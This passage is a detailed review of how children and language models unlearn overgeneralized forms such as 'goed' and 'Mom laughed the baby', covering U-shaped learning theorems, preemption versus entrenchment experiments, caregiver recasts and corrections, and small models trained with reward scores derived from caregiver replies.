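Any class that a learner can master with at most two final grammars can also be mastered without U-shapes, provided the learner may keep switching among correct grammars forever. When three or more final grammars are allowed, some classes require a U-shape even if the learner may keep switching.

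Another proof, for the third row, has more of the flavour of rules and exceptions. Give the learner a finite list of sentences from which it guesses a larger language that contains the list and more besides. Then keep repeating the sentences on the list. If the list alone is also a language in the class, the learner must eventually switch to it, since it may never hear anything else. Now start presenting new sentences from the larger language, and the learner has to go back to its first guess. It has found the right answer, abandoned it and returned. (The full proof also has to make sure that the class can be learned at all.)

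The learner in Carlucci and Case's proof starts with the broad pattern, switches to a memorized list and then returns to the broad pattern. Carlucci and Case point out that this order differs from the usual description of children, who start with memorized forms, overapply the rule and then learn to use both. They think it would be far-fetched to draw firm conclusions about people from the proof.

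There are other reasons for caution. A U-shape in these theorems concerns the grammar of a whole language, and a two-year-old who says "went" hardly has a correct grammar of English. A learner also counts as U-shaped if even one ordering of the sentences produces a U-shape, even if it would learn smoothly from ordinary speech. The classes of languages in the proofs are highly artificial. In one, each language is a set of numbers, and at least one of its two smallest numbers encodes a program that generates the set. Carlucci and Case expect more natural examples to exist, but finding them is an open problem. They also leave open whether U-shapes are necessary for a learner that has access to its last guess and can store a few past sentences, which is closer to the human case. They conjecture that U-shapes are necessary there too, at least once the memory holds more than a very few items.

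The fourth row of the table is closest to how a network trains, because each update depends mainly on the current weights and the current examples. The theorem for that row guarantees that any class learnable in this way is also learnable without U-shapes, but possibly by a different learner. The usual method of adjusting weights may still produce U-shapes, as it did in Sabatelli's experiment with the sine wave.

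## How learners stop overapplying a pattern without being corrected

Children who say "goed" will hear adults say "went" in its place thousands of times. Other overapplied patterns are harder to unlearn because the adult language has no single word that replaces the error. English-speaking children hear "the ball rolled" and "he rolled the ball", or "the water is boiling" and "Dad boiled some water". They infer that a verb describing an event can also describe causing it. They usually extend this to new verbs correctly, but they sometimes say things like "Mom laughed the baby", meaning Mom made the baby laugh.

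Adults don't say "he fell the ball", but they rarely correct it systematically when children do. Children also can't assume a sentence is wrong just because they haven't heard it, since most of the sentences they will need are new. A child may never have heard "I dropped the ball" or "he fell the ball", and the child can't tell from this that only the second is an error. This problem is called Baker's paradox, after the linguist C. L. Baker, who described it in 1979.

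Ramscar and Yarlett (2007), in *Linguistic Self-Correction in the Absence of Feedback*, set out the usual argument. If a child's grammar allows too little, adults will soon say something it doesn't allow, and the child can adjust. If it allows everything adults say plus "Mom laughed the baby", every adult sentence will fit it, so the child seems to need negative evidence, meaning information that a form is not allowed. This evidence is direct when someone signals an error and indirect when the learner infers it from what people never say.

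### Preemption and entrenchment

Linguists have debated two accounts of indirect negative evidence for decades. In one, called preemption, a learner learns to avoid a form because other people use a competing form with the same meaning. For example, when Mom causes a baby to laugh, adults say "Mom made the baby laugh". A child who hears this often enough can infer that "Mom laughed the baby" isn't an option, since otherwise somebody would have said it.

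In entrenchment, a learner comes to avoid a new use of a word after often hearing it used in other ways. The evidence against "laughed the baby" includes "Mom made the baby laugh", but also "the baby laughed", "she's always laughing" and "don't laugh at me". After a couple of thousand such sentences, the absence of "laughed the baby" starts to look like more than chance. A child who had often heard "the baby giggled", but never heard anyone talk about making a baby giggle, would therefore have evidence against "Mom giggled the baby" under entrenchment but not under preemption.

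The idea of preemption comes from the study of word forms, where "went" preempts "goed". It is closely related to the blocking account of Marcus and his colleagues, but it concerns what a learner infers from hearing a word rather than what happens when a speaker retrieves one.

Researchers can rarely separate the two accounts using data from people, because every sentence that counts for preemption also counts for entrenchment. Verbs that are common overall also tend to be common in sentences like "made the baby laugh". Researchers usually ask people to rate errors with many different verbs, then test whether the ratings follow each verb's total frequency or its frequency in the competing construction. When the two frequencies are strongly correlated, researchers can't tell which one matters.

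Studies of entrenchment and preemption have had inconsistent results. In *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (2015), people aged 5–6, 9–10 and 18–22 rated errors such as "Daddy giggled the baby". The two older groups disliked an error more if the verb was frequent overall (entrenchment), but no group's ratings followed the frequency of the competing construction (preemption). In *Effects of both preemption and entrenchment in the retreat from verb overgeneralization*, Ambridge, Barak and colleagues reanalysed earlier studies whose results seemed to conflict and found both effects. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* covered English, Japanese, Hindi, Hebrew and K'iche', a Mayan language, but couldn't distinguish the two effects because the frequencies were too closely correlated.

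### Artificial languages that separate the two

An invented language avoids this problem because the experimenter decides what learners hear and how often. In *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge taught such a language to 80 English-speaking adults, whose task was to learn to speak like a frog called Freddie. Each sentence consisted of a verb and one of two particles, "gos" or "kem", and came with an animation showing its meaning.

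The adults heard "chila gos" (with "chila" meaning bounce) 64 times and "tombat kem" (roll) 64 times. They heard "coomo" (drop) 32 times with each particle, so they knew that some verbs could take both. The two groups heard exactly the same sentences. Only the meaning of "kem" differed:

| Sentence | Meaning for the entrenchment group | Meaning for the preemption group |
|---|---|---|
| "coomo gos" | He dropped the ball | He dropped the ball |
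| "coomo kem" | The ball dropped | He made the ball drop |

The adults then rated "chila kem", which they had never heard. In the preemption group it meant almost the same as "chila gos", so each of the 64 times they heard "chila gos", Freddie could have said "chila kem" instead. In the entrenchment group it meant something different, so the learners' only evidence was that they knew "chila" well and had never heard it with "kem". Both groups also rated "panjol kem", whose verb was new to them. Learners who had picked up a restriction on "chila" should rate "chila kem" lower than "panjol kem".

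Only the preemption group showed an effect. The Bayes factor, which expresses how much better the results fit an effect than no effect, was 139 for preemption and 0.09 for entrenchment, so the entrenchment results fit no effect about eleven times better than an effect. The pattern was similar when the adults produced sentences themselves.

In *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment*, Samara and colleagues (2023) report five experiments of this kind with adults and children. Some used nouns that imitate animal sounds, such as "squeako", instead of verbs. Preemption appeared in all five experiments and entrenchment in none, and three gave positive evidence that entrenchment had no effect. Samara and colleagues conclude that forms compete only if they mean the same or nearly the same thing.

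This study is the best evidence on people because its design removes the correlation that confounds the rating studies. It is weaker evidence that entrenchment never happens, because children hear a common English verb thousands of times, and 64 hearings may be too few for an absence to mean much. That could also explain why the 2015 study found an effect of overall frequency in nine-year-olds and adults but not in five-year-olds.

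### Children who improved without hearing the right form

Preemption and entrenchment both require the child to keep hearing adults talk. Ramscar and Yarlett tested whether children could recover from an error without hearing anything new. They chose irregular plurals because children learn these slowly, and many nine-year-olds still get common ones wrong.

Twelve children with an average age of four years two months often had the correct plurals of irregular nouns in memory, even though they usually didn't say them. When they produced plurals for these nouns, 20% were correct, 51% were overregularized, like "mouses", and the rest were bare singulars. But when one puppet said "mouses" and another said "mice", the same children picked the puppet with the right word 66% of the time, and they matched words like "mice" to the right picture 81% of the time.

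Ramscar and Yarlett explain this with a model in which each plural has a strength between 0 and 1. Every encounter with a plural closes part of the remaining gap to 1, so gains are large at first and then tail off. Regular plurals also strengthen one another because they share an ending, which at its peak makes them grow about 16 times as fast as an irregular in the version of the model with 50 regular nouns and one irregular. For that lone irregular, the equations reduce to

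support for "mice" = a − (1 − a) × r

where a is the strength of "mice" and r is the average strength of the regular plurals. Below zero, the child says "mouses". By the time r has reached 0.8, a is only about 0.23, and the result is roughly −0.39. The regular plurals then run out of room to grow. Once r is close to 1, the formula becomes 2a − 1, and "mice" wins as soon as its own strength passes one half.

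Naming mice, or just seeing them, should reactivate and strengthen the memory of the word "mice", even in a child who says "mouses" aloud. The same exercise also strengthens the regular plurals, so it should help children who are past the low point of the curve and harm those who haven't reached it.

In the first test, ten children aged five and six named pictures of 18 regular and six irregular nouns for a puppet, four times over nine days. The experimenter praised them whatever they said. Correct irregular plurals rose from 3.3 out of six in the first two sessions to 3.9 in the last two, and overregularized plurals fell from 2.3 to 1.7. These children might have heard correct plurals such as "mice" at home between sessions, so Ramscar and Yarlett repeated the experiment with 30 children in a single 20-minute visit. Correct irregular plurals rose less, from 2.5 to 2.8. Two people who listened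 to the experimenters' praise couldn't tell whether it followed a right or wrong answer.

The average concealed opposite changes. Children who had produced irregular plurals at the start rose from 3.57 correct to 4.03. Those who had produced almost none fell from 0.56 to 0.38, while their overregularizations rose from 5.31 to 5.56. Chance variation usually makes high first scores fall and low ones rise on a second test, so this split is more convincing than the small numbers suggest. The same split appeared when a group of mostly four-year-olds was added to the data from the nine-day experiment.

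In the last experiment, four-year-olds and six-year-olds looked at pictures of the objects between two tests and said whether they had seen such things before, without even naming them. Control groups did the same with blocks of colour. Each score below is the number of correct irregular plurals minus the number of overregularized ones, so it can range from −6 to 6.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
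| Six-year-olds, pictures of the objects | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Six-year-olds, colours | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Four-year-olds, pictures of the objects | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Four-year-olds, colours | −0.75 | −1.1 |

After the same practice, the older children improved and the younger ones got worse. Each group had only about a dozen children, so the details are uncertain. The younger children's decline is significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only for a decline, and the comparison with the control groups falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. There is much stronger evidence for the difference between the two ages. No child was followed through both a fall and a recovery, so the U shape is inferred from children of different ages.

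These children had to know "mice" already, but nobody had to correct "mouses" or even say "mice" in front of them. The result therefore answers Baker's paradox for errors whose correct form the child already knows, but it doesn't directly extend to errors like "Mom laughed the baby". It also has no close counterpart in language models, because their weights don't change when they produce text or read a prompt.

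A later account by the same group, *Error and expectation in language learning* (Ramscar, Dye and McCauley, 2013), is closer to how language models learn. It describes a model that adjusts its expectations according to whether its predictions succeed, and that learns irregular plurals along the same course as children. Language models also learn by predicting and, like children, receive no list of forbidden sentences. Two studies from 2026 tested whether preemption emerges in language models and reached opposite conclusions.

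### Evidence that language models show preemption

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested 14 models on 120 combinations of a verb and a construction. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA-2. Eighty of the combinations involved verbs of giving and telling, as in "she donated the paintings to the museum" and the odd-sounding "she donated the museum the paintings". The other 40 involved causing ("laugh", "melt") and filling or covering ("pour", "spray").

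Their measure is based on surprisal, which is high for improbable words:

surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word, given the words before it)

Each extra bit of surprisal means half the probability. For every verb, Guo and colleagues subtracted the conventional sentence's average surprisal per word from the unconventional sentence's. A large difference means that the model assigns a much higher probability per word to the conventional sentence.

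For the 80 verbs of giving and telling, the differences in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 correlated at 0.79 with human preferences, which came from 50,000 choices between two sentences. The correlation was generally higher for larger models. Within Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text, it rose from 0.52 at 160 million weights to 0.78 at 12 billion.

To separate preemption from entrenchment, they compared 20 verbs that have one dominant competing construction with 20 that don't, matched for overall frequency. Entrenchment predicts similar results for both groups. In the same LLaMA-2 model, the difference in surprisal between unconventional and conventional sentences averaged 2.36 bits per word for verbs with a competitor and 0.91 for verbs without one. A typical word in the unconventional sentence was therefore about one-fifth as probable as in the conventional sentence for verbs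 with a competitor, and about half as probable for the others.

This result may have a simpler explanation because of how the verbs were classified. A verb could count as having no competitor if no construction made up more than 45% of its uses, so the group might include verbs that people use both ways. A model that has read both versions will not strongly prefer either.

The main regression has a similar weakness. Its preemption score for a verb is

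(conventional uses + 1) ÷ (conventional uses + unconventional uses + 2)

Among verbs with no unconventional uses, one with 1,000 conventional uses scores 0.999 and one with 20 scores 0.955. Fifty times as much evidence from the competing form barely changes the score, whereas 1,000 unconventional uses would lower the first verb's score to 0.5. The score therefore mostly reflects whether people use the unconventional form at all. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with a plain count of conventional uses, which is closer to what should matter under preemption, the regression explained 41% of the variation between verbs instead of 68%.

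Their last experiment directly changed how often the model saw each form. They trained the smallest GPT-2 further on 5,000 made-up sentences per condition, with ten target verbs and five random seeds. Tripling the frequency of the conventional form widened the difference by 0.73 bits. Making the two forms equally frequent narrowed it by 0.43 bits, and tripling the unconventional form narrowed it by 0.29 bits. Results for verbs outside the experiment hardly changed.

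Guo and colleagues regard the gap between 0.73 and 0.29 as a sign of preemption, since a model that only copied frequencies should respond equally in both directions. They also concede that GPT-2 had already been trained on far more conventional sentences, so one kind of training reinforced an existing preference while the other worked against it. Extra training of a finished model also can't reveal how it acquired that preference.

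### Evidence against preemption for single verbs

Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, trained models with 115 million weights from scratch and controlled the training text, which was 26 million words from CHILDES. They reduced every verb to its basic form, so that "laughed" and "laughing" both counted as evidence about "laugh".

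The study covered the verbs "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". Models trained on the full text passed a preliminary check, since they preferred sentences like "Tommy make Mary laugh" to "Tommy laugh Mary" for all six verbs and showed the opposite preference for verbs like "hit". The aim was to find which sentences in the training text were responsible for these preferences.

For each verb, Wang and colleagues made two versions of the training text. "Laugh" occurs 1,781 times as a verb, 99 of them in sentences such as "you made me laugh". They removed those 99 sentences from one version and 99 other sentences containing "laugh" from the other. This kept the verb equally frequent in both, so if only frequency mattered, the two versions should produce the same results. If preemption is at work, models trained without the "made me laugh" sentences should assign a higher probability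 to "Tommy laugh Mary", because the evidence against it is missing from their training text.

The opposite happened for most of the verbs. Models gave the error a lower probability when the "made me laugh" sentences were missing, so training on the correct form had made the error more likely. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from verbs like "boil" that a verb used in one construction can also be used in the other, since people say both "she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil". A sentence about making someone laugh would then be evidence that "laugh" can be used like "boil".

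Removing such sentences for every verb at once, 7,452 in all, gave a different result. Compared with removing the same number of other verb uses, it made the error more probable, as preemption predicts, though the effect was generally weak. Losing the link between the two constructions could explain why the removal no longer lowered the error's probability, but not why the probability rose.

Another test suggests that groups of verbs provide real negative evidence. Wang and colleagues removed the sentences only for the 174 verbs they had identified as intransitive (verbs that don't normally take an object) and kept them for verbs like "boil". The models could still learn the link, but for most of the six verbs, though not "laugh", the effect was close to that of removing all the sentences. So a model may learn something from the fact that people make others laugh, cry and sneeze but never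 "laugh", "cry" or "sneeze" them, even if it learns nothing of the kind from "laugh" alone. Theories of preemption usually treat it as working verb by verb, and nobody has yet tested this group effect in people.

The finding that a verb's own competing form promotes the error calls for some caution because there is little evidence for some verbs, with only 31 relevant sentences for "sneeze" and 15 for "smile". When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary word forms, the effect for those two verbs reversed, which is consistent with preemption.

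They also followed the models during training and found that, after a batch of text containing a sentence like "made me laugh", the probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences tended to move in the same direction. But each batch held about 8,000 words, and other text in it that improved the model's handling of "laugh", or of short sentences about people, would also have moved both probabilities. A comparison with batches that lacked such a sentence would be more informative. The experiments that removed sentences are better evidence, and they support the narrower conclusion that, for most of these verbs, seeing the correct form did not make the error less likely.

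### Why the two measures disagree

Guo and colleagues measure the gap between two sentences, whereas Wang and colleagues measure the wrong sentence alone. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the invented example below, a model reads more sentences like "Mom made the baby laugh". The numbers are bits of surprisal per word, so a lower number means a more probable sentence.

| | Before | After |
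|---|---|---|
| "Mom laughed the baby" | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| "Mom made the baby laugh" | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Difference | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The difference has grown, which Guo and colleagues would count as stronger preemption, but only because the right sentence gained more probability than the wrong one. The wrong sentence still became more probable. This can happen with real models too. When Wang and colleagues scored their models by the difference, they seemed to find preemption for "go", "laugh" and "sneeze", but scoring the wrong sentence alone showed the reverse for these verbs.

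The studies also differ in model size, amount of training text and most of the verbs they test, so the measure may not explain the whole disagreement. Larger models might show preemption for single verbs even by the stricter test, but nobody has trained one from scratch with the relevant sentences removed.

The difference between the two sentences' scores shows which one a model is likely to produce to express that meaning. This corresponds naturally to the human data, in which people also chose between two sentences. But the difference can't show that the model has learned to disfavor the wrong sentence itself. Testing that requires scoring the wrong sentence alone and varying only the evidence that is supposed to count against it.

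A learner's error rate may depend on how strong the correct form is relative to the overregularized one. A child will say "goed" less often if "went" becomes stronger, even if "goed" stays exactly as strong as before. The children who practised naming mice probably improved in this way. However, the error remains available after this kind of recovery. If something later suppresses the correct form, or a new verb has no strong irregular form to compete with the regular one, the learner has acquired nothing that discourages the overapplied pattern.

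Wang and colleagues suspect that their models lacked information about meaning. Preemption depends on knowing that a speaker could have used the other form on the same occasion, and a transcript often doesn't show what was happening. Both groups of adults who learned Freddie's language heard identical sentences, and only the animations showed whether "gos" and "kem" were competitors. A model trained on the sentences alone would receive the same text in both conditions, so it couldn't learn a restriction in only one. Some CHILDES transcripts include notes on what was happening around the child, and Wang and colleagues propose training models on those notes as well.

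## How caregivers correct errors and what children do with the corrections

When a child says "mouses" and a parent answers "Yes, those are mice", both are talking about the same animals at the same moment, which gives the child good evidence that "mouses" and "mice" are competing forms of the same word. Researchers have argued for half a century over how much of this evidence children get and whether they use it.

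### From explicit correction to silence

A child can learn most from an explicit correction, which identifies the error and usually supplies the right form. *Words & Rules* (2008), a set of lecture slides, reproduces a conversation in which a child corrects a parent. The child first says "she readed all the rest", and the parent replies, "She read the whole thing to you, huh?" The child switches to "read". When the parent then says "I readed the beginning of it", the child objects, "Readed?", insists on "Read!" (pronounced "red") and asks, "Will you stop that, Papa?"

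This child knew the right form well enough to reject "readed" shortly after saying it. That fits the blocking account, in which children say "readed" when they fail to retrieve "read", better than the view that children accept both forms for a while. But this is only one conversation, and the parent had just said "read", which may have made the word easier to retrieve.

A reformulation, or recast, repeats what the child meant in the correct form but doesn't mention the error. *Conversation et Reformulation dans l’Acquisition du Langage* gives the example of a two-year-old who said that a lorry had "neus", meaning "pneus" (tyres). The mother agreed that it had "pneus, pneus", and the child said "pneus". The child can copy the correct form, but has to notice the difference and realize that it matters.

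A clarification request gives the child no form to copy. In *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, Fourtassi describes a child who says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk". The parent may have misheard, and the child can only make a repair he or she already knows how to make.

Acknowledgments and silence provide the least information, and an acknowledgment can mislead. *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995) quotes a child who said, "Mama isn't boy, he a girl", and an adult who replied, "That's right."

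### What parents respond to

That reply is typical of what Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found in 1970. Parents approved of what was true, whether or not it was grammatical. Seedhouse traces the idea that children receive no negative evidence to their study and quotes their conclusion that there was not "even a shred of evidence" that approval depended on syntax. Theorists then used the absence of negative evidence to argue that children must have built-in constraints on the grammars they consider.

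Brown and Hanlon studied explicit approval and disapproval, and later researchers studied subtler replies. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, studied 40 mothers with their children. The mothers of the youngest children repeated 21% of the children's ungrammatical sentences, either exactly or with changes. Several other studies also found that adults are more likely to expand or recast a sentence if it is ungrammatical, and to move on if it is grammatical.

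In *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, Chouinard and Clark (2003) followed five children from age two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated sentences with errors more often than they repeated correct ones. They reformulated errors of pronunciation, word form, vocabulary and syntax at similar rates, and did so more often for younger children. The French article puts the rate at 40 to 60% of errors before age three and a half, but other studies have reported rates as low as 15%.

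*Of Mouses and Mans* (Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari, 2024) is the largest of these corpus studies to focus on overregularization. It uses CHILDES transcripts to examine how parents and grandparents replied to 2,418 irregular plurals, right and wrong, said by 151 children under five.

| Adult's reply | After a correct plural (2,221) | After an overregularized plural (197) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the child's form | 855 (38%) | 32 (16%) |
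| Used a different form | 3 (0.1%) | 50 (25%) |
| Did not use the plural | 1,363 (61%) | 115 (58%) |

Only two of the 50 reformulations were explicit, with the adult saying "you mean" and the correct noun. These adults repeated correct forms more often than they reformulated errors, contrary to what Chouinard and Clark found. In 32 cases the adults repeated the child's error.

### Why a correction might work better than an example

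Matthew Saxton's contrast account, published in 1997, explains why a reformulation could do more than provide another example of the right form. If a child describes an event using "goed" and an adult immediately describes the same event using "went", the child can see that the two forms mean the same thing and conflict. The child then has a reason to reject "goed" as well as to learn "went". If the adult says "went" an hour later instead, the child hears the right form without the contrast.

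The idea resembles preemption, but here a child could learn as much from one well-timed reply as from many examples. It also requires the child to assume that the adult's form is right, which the child who objected to "readed" didn't always do.

Saxton tested the account on 36 children with an average age of five, using six invented verbs with irregular past tenses, such as "pell", which became "pold". Inventing the verbs let him control which forms of them the children heard. In one condition, the child tried to produce the past tense and then heard the correct form from an adult. In the other, the adult gave the correct form first and the child repeated it. The children later used the correct forms more often, and persisted in fewer errors, when the adult's form had followed their own attempt.

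Waller and colleagues calculated that the difference was large enough to detect with only six children. Saxton and colleagues repeated the result in 1998 and extended the learning period to five weeks.

These are the most relevant experiments on correcting an overapplied past-tense rule, since "pelled" for "pold" is the same kind of error as "goed" for "went". But a child who says "goed" may have said it hundreds of times, so there may be a habit to break that a child saying "pelled" for the first time doesn't have. Saxton also set out to teach the verbs, which gave the children good reason to attend to the adult's verb forms. At home, a parent who reformulates a child's sentence is usually continuing a conversation about something else.

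### The objection that the feedback is too noisy

Parents give some of the same kinds of reply to errors and to correct sentences. Marcus (1993) calculated in *Negative evidence in language acquisition* that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably certain that it was ungrammatical.

Some invented figures show why the number is so large. Suppose parents give a certain reply to 20% of ungrammatical sentences and 10% of grammatical ones. Each time the child hears that reply, the odds that the sentence is ungrammatical double. Each time the child doesn't hear it, the odds fall by a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.9. Taking logarithms makes it possible to add these changes together, and the average gain from repeating an ungrammatical sentence is

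0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.044

To move from even odds to odds of 19 to 1, a child needs a total log-odds gain of ln(19), or about 2.94. That takes around 66 repetitions of the same wrong sentence, and few children repeat one that often.

How much a child can learn from a reformulation depends on how often adults reformulate errors and how often they reformulate correct forms. In Waller and colleagues' corpus, adults reformulated a plural, meaning they replied with a different form of it, after 25% of errors but only 0.1% of correct plurals. Of the 53 plurals that received such a reply, 50 (94%) were wrong. A child who somehow knew this could give up "mouses" after one reformulation, which would take about four errors on average to get. Waller and colleagues call the information modest because they average over all replies, most of which contain no reformulation. When an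 adult doesn't reformulate a plural, the chance that it was wrong falls only from 8% to 6%.

Marcus also argued that the pattern may be an artifact of how researchers define the replies, an objection that applies to the 94% as well. Nearly everything parents say is grammatical, so when they repeat a child's words exactly, those words will usually have been grammatical too. Similarly, a parent's "mice" counts as a reformulation if the child said "mouses" and as a repetition if the child said "mice". The corpus largely supports his argument. Adults used the plural in 42% of their replies to errors and 39% of their replies to correct forms, so they were only slightly more likely to use the word after an error.

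Most of this "feedback" is therefore ordinary correct English that happens to follow an error. It could still help even if parents don't intend it as a correction, but the contrast account requires that hearing "mice" just after saying "mouses" helps more than hearing it at other times. Counting parents' replies can't establish that.

Marcus also objected that no kind of feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of errors. The data from Morgan and colleagues support him, at least on types of errors. Adults recast about 35% of the nouns that Adam and Sarah used without a required article, but only 8% of Adam's ungrammatical questions and 6% of Sarah's. *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning* (Bala, Heim and colleagues, 2026) found that the frequency and complexity of caregivers' feedback on questions and answers also changed as children developed.

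Marcus concluded that children need internal mechanisms to unlearn errors. Those mechanisms needn't be innate rules of grammar. *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition* (MacWhinney, 2004) lists several alternatives, including competition between forms, indirect negative evidence and children's monitoring of their own speech.

The objection about noise seems especially strong for clarification requests, since a caregiver might say "Hm?" because the child mumbled or a lorry drove past. Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2023) looked for a usable signal in caregivers' natural feedback. Fourtassi describes such replies as probabilistic cues that correlate with whether a child's sentence was grammatical. Even a weak correlation may help a learner that pools thousands of replies to many sentences, instead of judging one sentence at a time as in Marcus's calculation.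 Experiments that reward small language models for sentences unlikely to prompt a clarification request rely on this kind of pooling.

The type of error also matters. Nikolaus and colleagues trained a program to recognize ungrammatical sentences in context and applied it to 276,200 utterances from 321 children. At least 40% of the errors involved leaving out something obligatory, like the missing "I" in "Need some milk". A child asked to repeat such a sentence may fix it just by saying it more fully, but to fix "goed" the child has to replace a word, and "Hm?" doesn't indicate which one.

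### Repairing a sentence and changing a habit

Chouinard and Clark found several signs that children attend to reformulations. The children repeated the corrected words, said "yeah" or "uh-huh" before continuing, picked up new information and objected when the adult had misunderstood. But a child who repeats "pneus" has repaired one word, and may well say "neus" again the next day.

Even immediate repair is less common than the examples suggest. After the 50 reformulations in Waller and colleagues' corpus, children attempted the plural again only seven times and repeated the error in five of them. The usual figure for corrections is two out of 50, or 4%, but in most of the other cases the child didn't try the word again. Morgan and colleagues discuss a 1992 study by Farrar in which children aged 23 months were two to three times more likely to imitate a grammatical element when it came in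 a recast than in another kind of reply. After a recast, they were also three times more likely to repeat their original ungrammatical sentence, so recasts may encourage children to repeat things in general.

Morgan and colleagues looked for longer-lasting effects in the records of Adam, Eve and Sarah. They examined more than 9,000 singular nouns that needed an article such as "a" or "the", about half of which lacked one. They also examined about 4,000 questions beginning with words like "what" and "where". The children often left out or misplaced the auxiliary verb in these questions, as in "Why you didn't put the top on?"

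They first checked whether the child's next noun had an article. Adam supplied one 23% of the time after a recast and 34% of the time after an adult moved on. For Eve the figures were 29% and 37%. When they compared only uses of the same noun within the next turn or two, the type of reply made no significant difference for any of the children.

Testing for cumulative effects of recasts is harder because children improve with age while recasts accumulate. For all three children, the total number of recasts correlated strongly with how often the child used articles. Morgan and colleagues point out that the number of animal crackers the children had eaten would probably correlate with article use too, since it also grows with age. Once they controlled for time, no positive correlation between recasts and article use remained.

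They then used a method from economics to test whether one quantity predicts another. After removing the upward trend, they predicted each session's share of correct nouns from the child's earlier sessions, and checked whether adding the number of recasts in those sessions improved the prediction. It did, but the relationship was mostly the opposite of what they would expect from corrections. In the weeks after sessions with many recasts, the children tended to use fewer articles than predicted. The results for questions were similar.

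Recasts seem unlikely to have done any harm. Adults can only recast a missing article if the child leaves one out, so frequent recasts are partly a sign that the child is making more errors than usual. The method adjusts for the child's earlier accuracy, but it can only estimate that accuracy from a few hours of recordings. At the longest delays, some of the effects for Eve and Sarah were positive, so a delayed benefit is also possible. The study is better evidence that recasts brought no clear benefit within about three months than that they did harm.

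It is also less directly relevant to "goed" than Saxton's experiments. A child who hears a missing article supplied still has to work out where else articles belong, perhaps before all nouns, all singular nouns or only nouns for countable things. Morgan and colleagues note that recasts never include an explanation of the error. Adults also don't always correct the whole sentence. One replied to "Sun fall down" with "The sun fall down?", adding the article but leaving the verb uncorrected. A reformulation of "mouses" is much narrower, since the child only has to replace one word.

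Waller and colleagues tested this easier case in two experiments with three- and four-year-olds. The children helped an experimenter repair a "dream machine" by describing pictures over a video call. For some children or words, the experimenter said the correct plural before the child's turn, and for the others afterwards, whether or not the child had made an error. All the children therefore heard the correct forms equally often. In the first experiment, with 56 children, the experimenter needed to know the number of objects, as in "one snake and two snowmen". In the second, with 99 children, the experimenter needed to know the nouns themselves.

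| Experiment | When the adult said the correct plural | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number mattered | Before the child spoke | 68% | 48% |
| Number mattered | After the child spoke | 69% | 64% |
| Nouns mattered | Before the child spoke | 81% | 55% |
| Nouns mattered | After the child spoke | 85% | 61% |

Reformulations had no reliable effect when the children were concentrating on numbers, but when the nouns mattered, reformulations worked about as well as examples given in advance. Practice alone probably doesn't explain that improvement, because in Ramscar and Yarlett's experiments it made similar children slightly worse.

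These results suggest that children can learn from reformulations if they are attending to the word. They don't support the idea that a correction works better because it follows an error. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, however, because children who heard "mice" before their attempt usually went on to say it themselves, while those who heard it afterwards had often said "mouses" again. Waller and colleagues accept that asking children to repeat the correction might have helped. In Saxton's experiment, children who heard the correct form before their attempt also repeated it, yet correction after an attempt still worked better. The children's age, the novelty of the verbs or the explicit teaching could explain the different result.

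Some evidence suggests that corrections become more effective with time. According to Waller and colleagues, the advantage of correction grew considerably over the five weeks of Saxton's study. They gave their own final test at the end of a session of about 15 minutes, so the children who heard the right form in advance may have learned it faster without remembering it longer.

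## Small language models trained on caregiver responses

Some researchers use small language models to test whether clarification requests or reformulations eliminate errors like "goed" sooner. The models can start out identical and then receive one kind of feedback each. This experiment can't be done with children, because every child hears a mixture of replies and withholding one kind for years would be unethical.

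In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) compared four kinds of feedback by adapting a method that Nikolaus and Fourtassi had developed for clarification requests.

### Turning replies into a score

In the first of the method's three steps, a small model learns to predict the next word in CHILDES transcripts, using only what caregivers said to children. Liu and colleagues trained copies of a two-layer version of GPT-2 on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words. These copies serve as the baseline because they have learned from input alone.

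The second step is to train a reward model, a separate model whose scores will steer the first one. The training data are pairs consisting of something a child said and the caregiver's next reply. Software labels each reply with a number, for example according to whether it is a clarification request. The reward model then learns to predict that number from the child's words alone, by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the labels. The best prediction under that rule is an average:

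score of an utterance ≈ average label of the replies to utterances like it

The averaging pools noisy replies to many similar sentences. Marcus's calculation was for a single repeated sentence, so it did not account for this pooling. It is unknown whether children pool replies in the same way.

In the third step, the baseline model produces utterances, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring utterances more probable. Roughly, it maximizes

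average score − β × distance from the baseline model

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved and β sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well. Liu and colleagues also gave a score of −1 to any utterance that was shorter than three words or failed to end within 20.

In place of a real caregiver, a reward model scores the language model's sentences by estimating how a caregiver would answer a child. But the language model learned from adult language and sounds like an adult. The baseline, for example, produced "have you not any other little boys?" Few children say anything like that, so the reward model has to score sentences unlike those it was trained on.

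### What a single number leaves out

If a child says "he goed home" and an adult answers, "Yes, he went home," the reply contains the right form, and the child can find the wrong one by comparing the two sentences. A numerical score, such as 0.3, would not show which word was wrong or what the right form is.

The effect on training is easiest to see in the simplest version of this method, which moves the weights in whatever direction increases

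(score − average score) × ln P(utterance)

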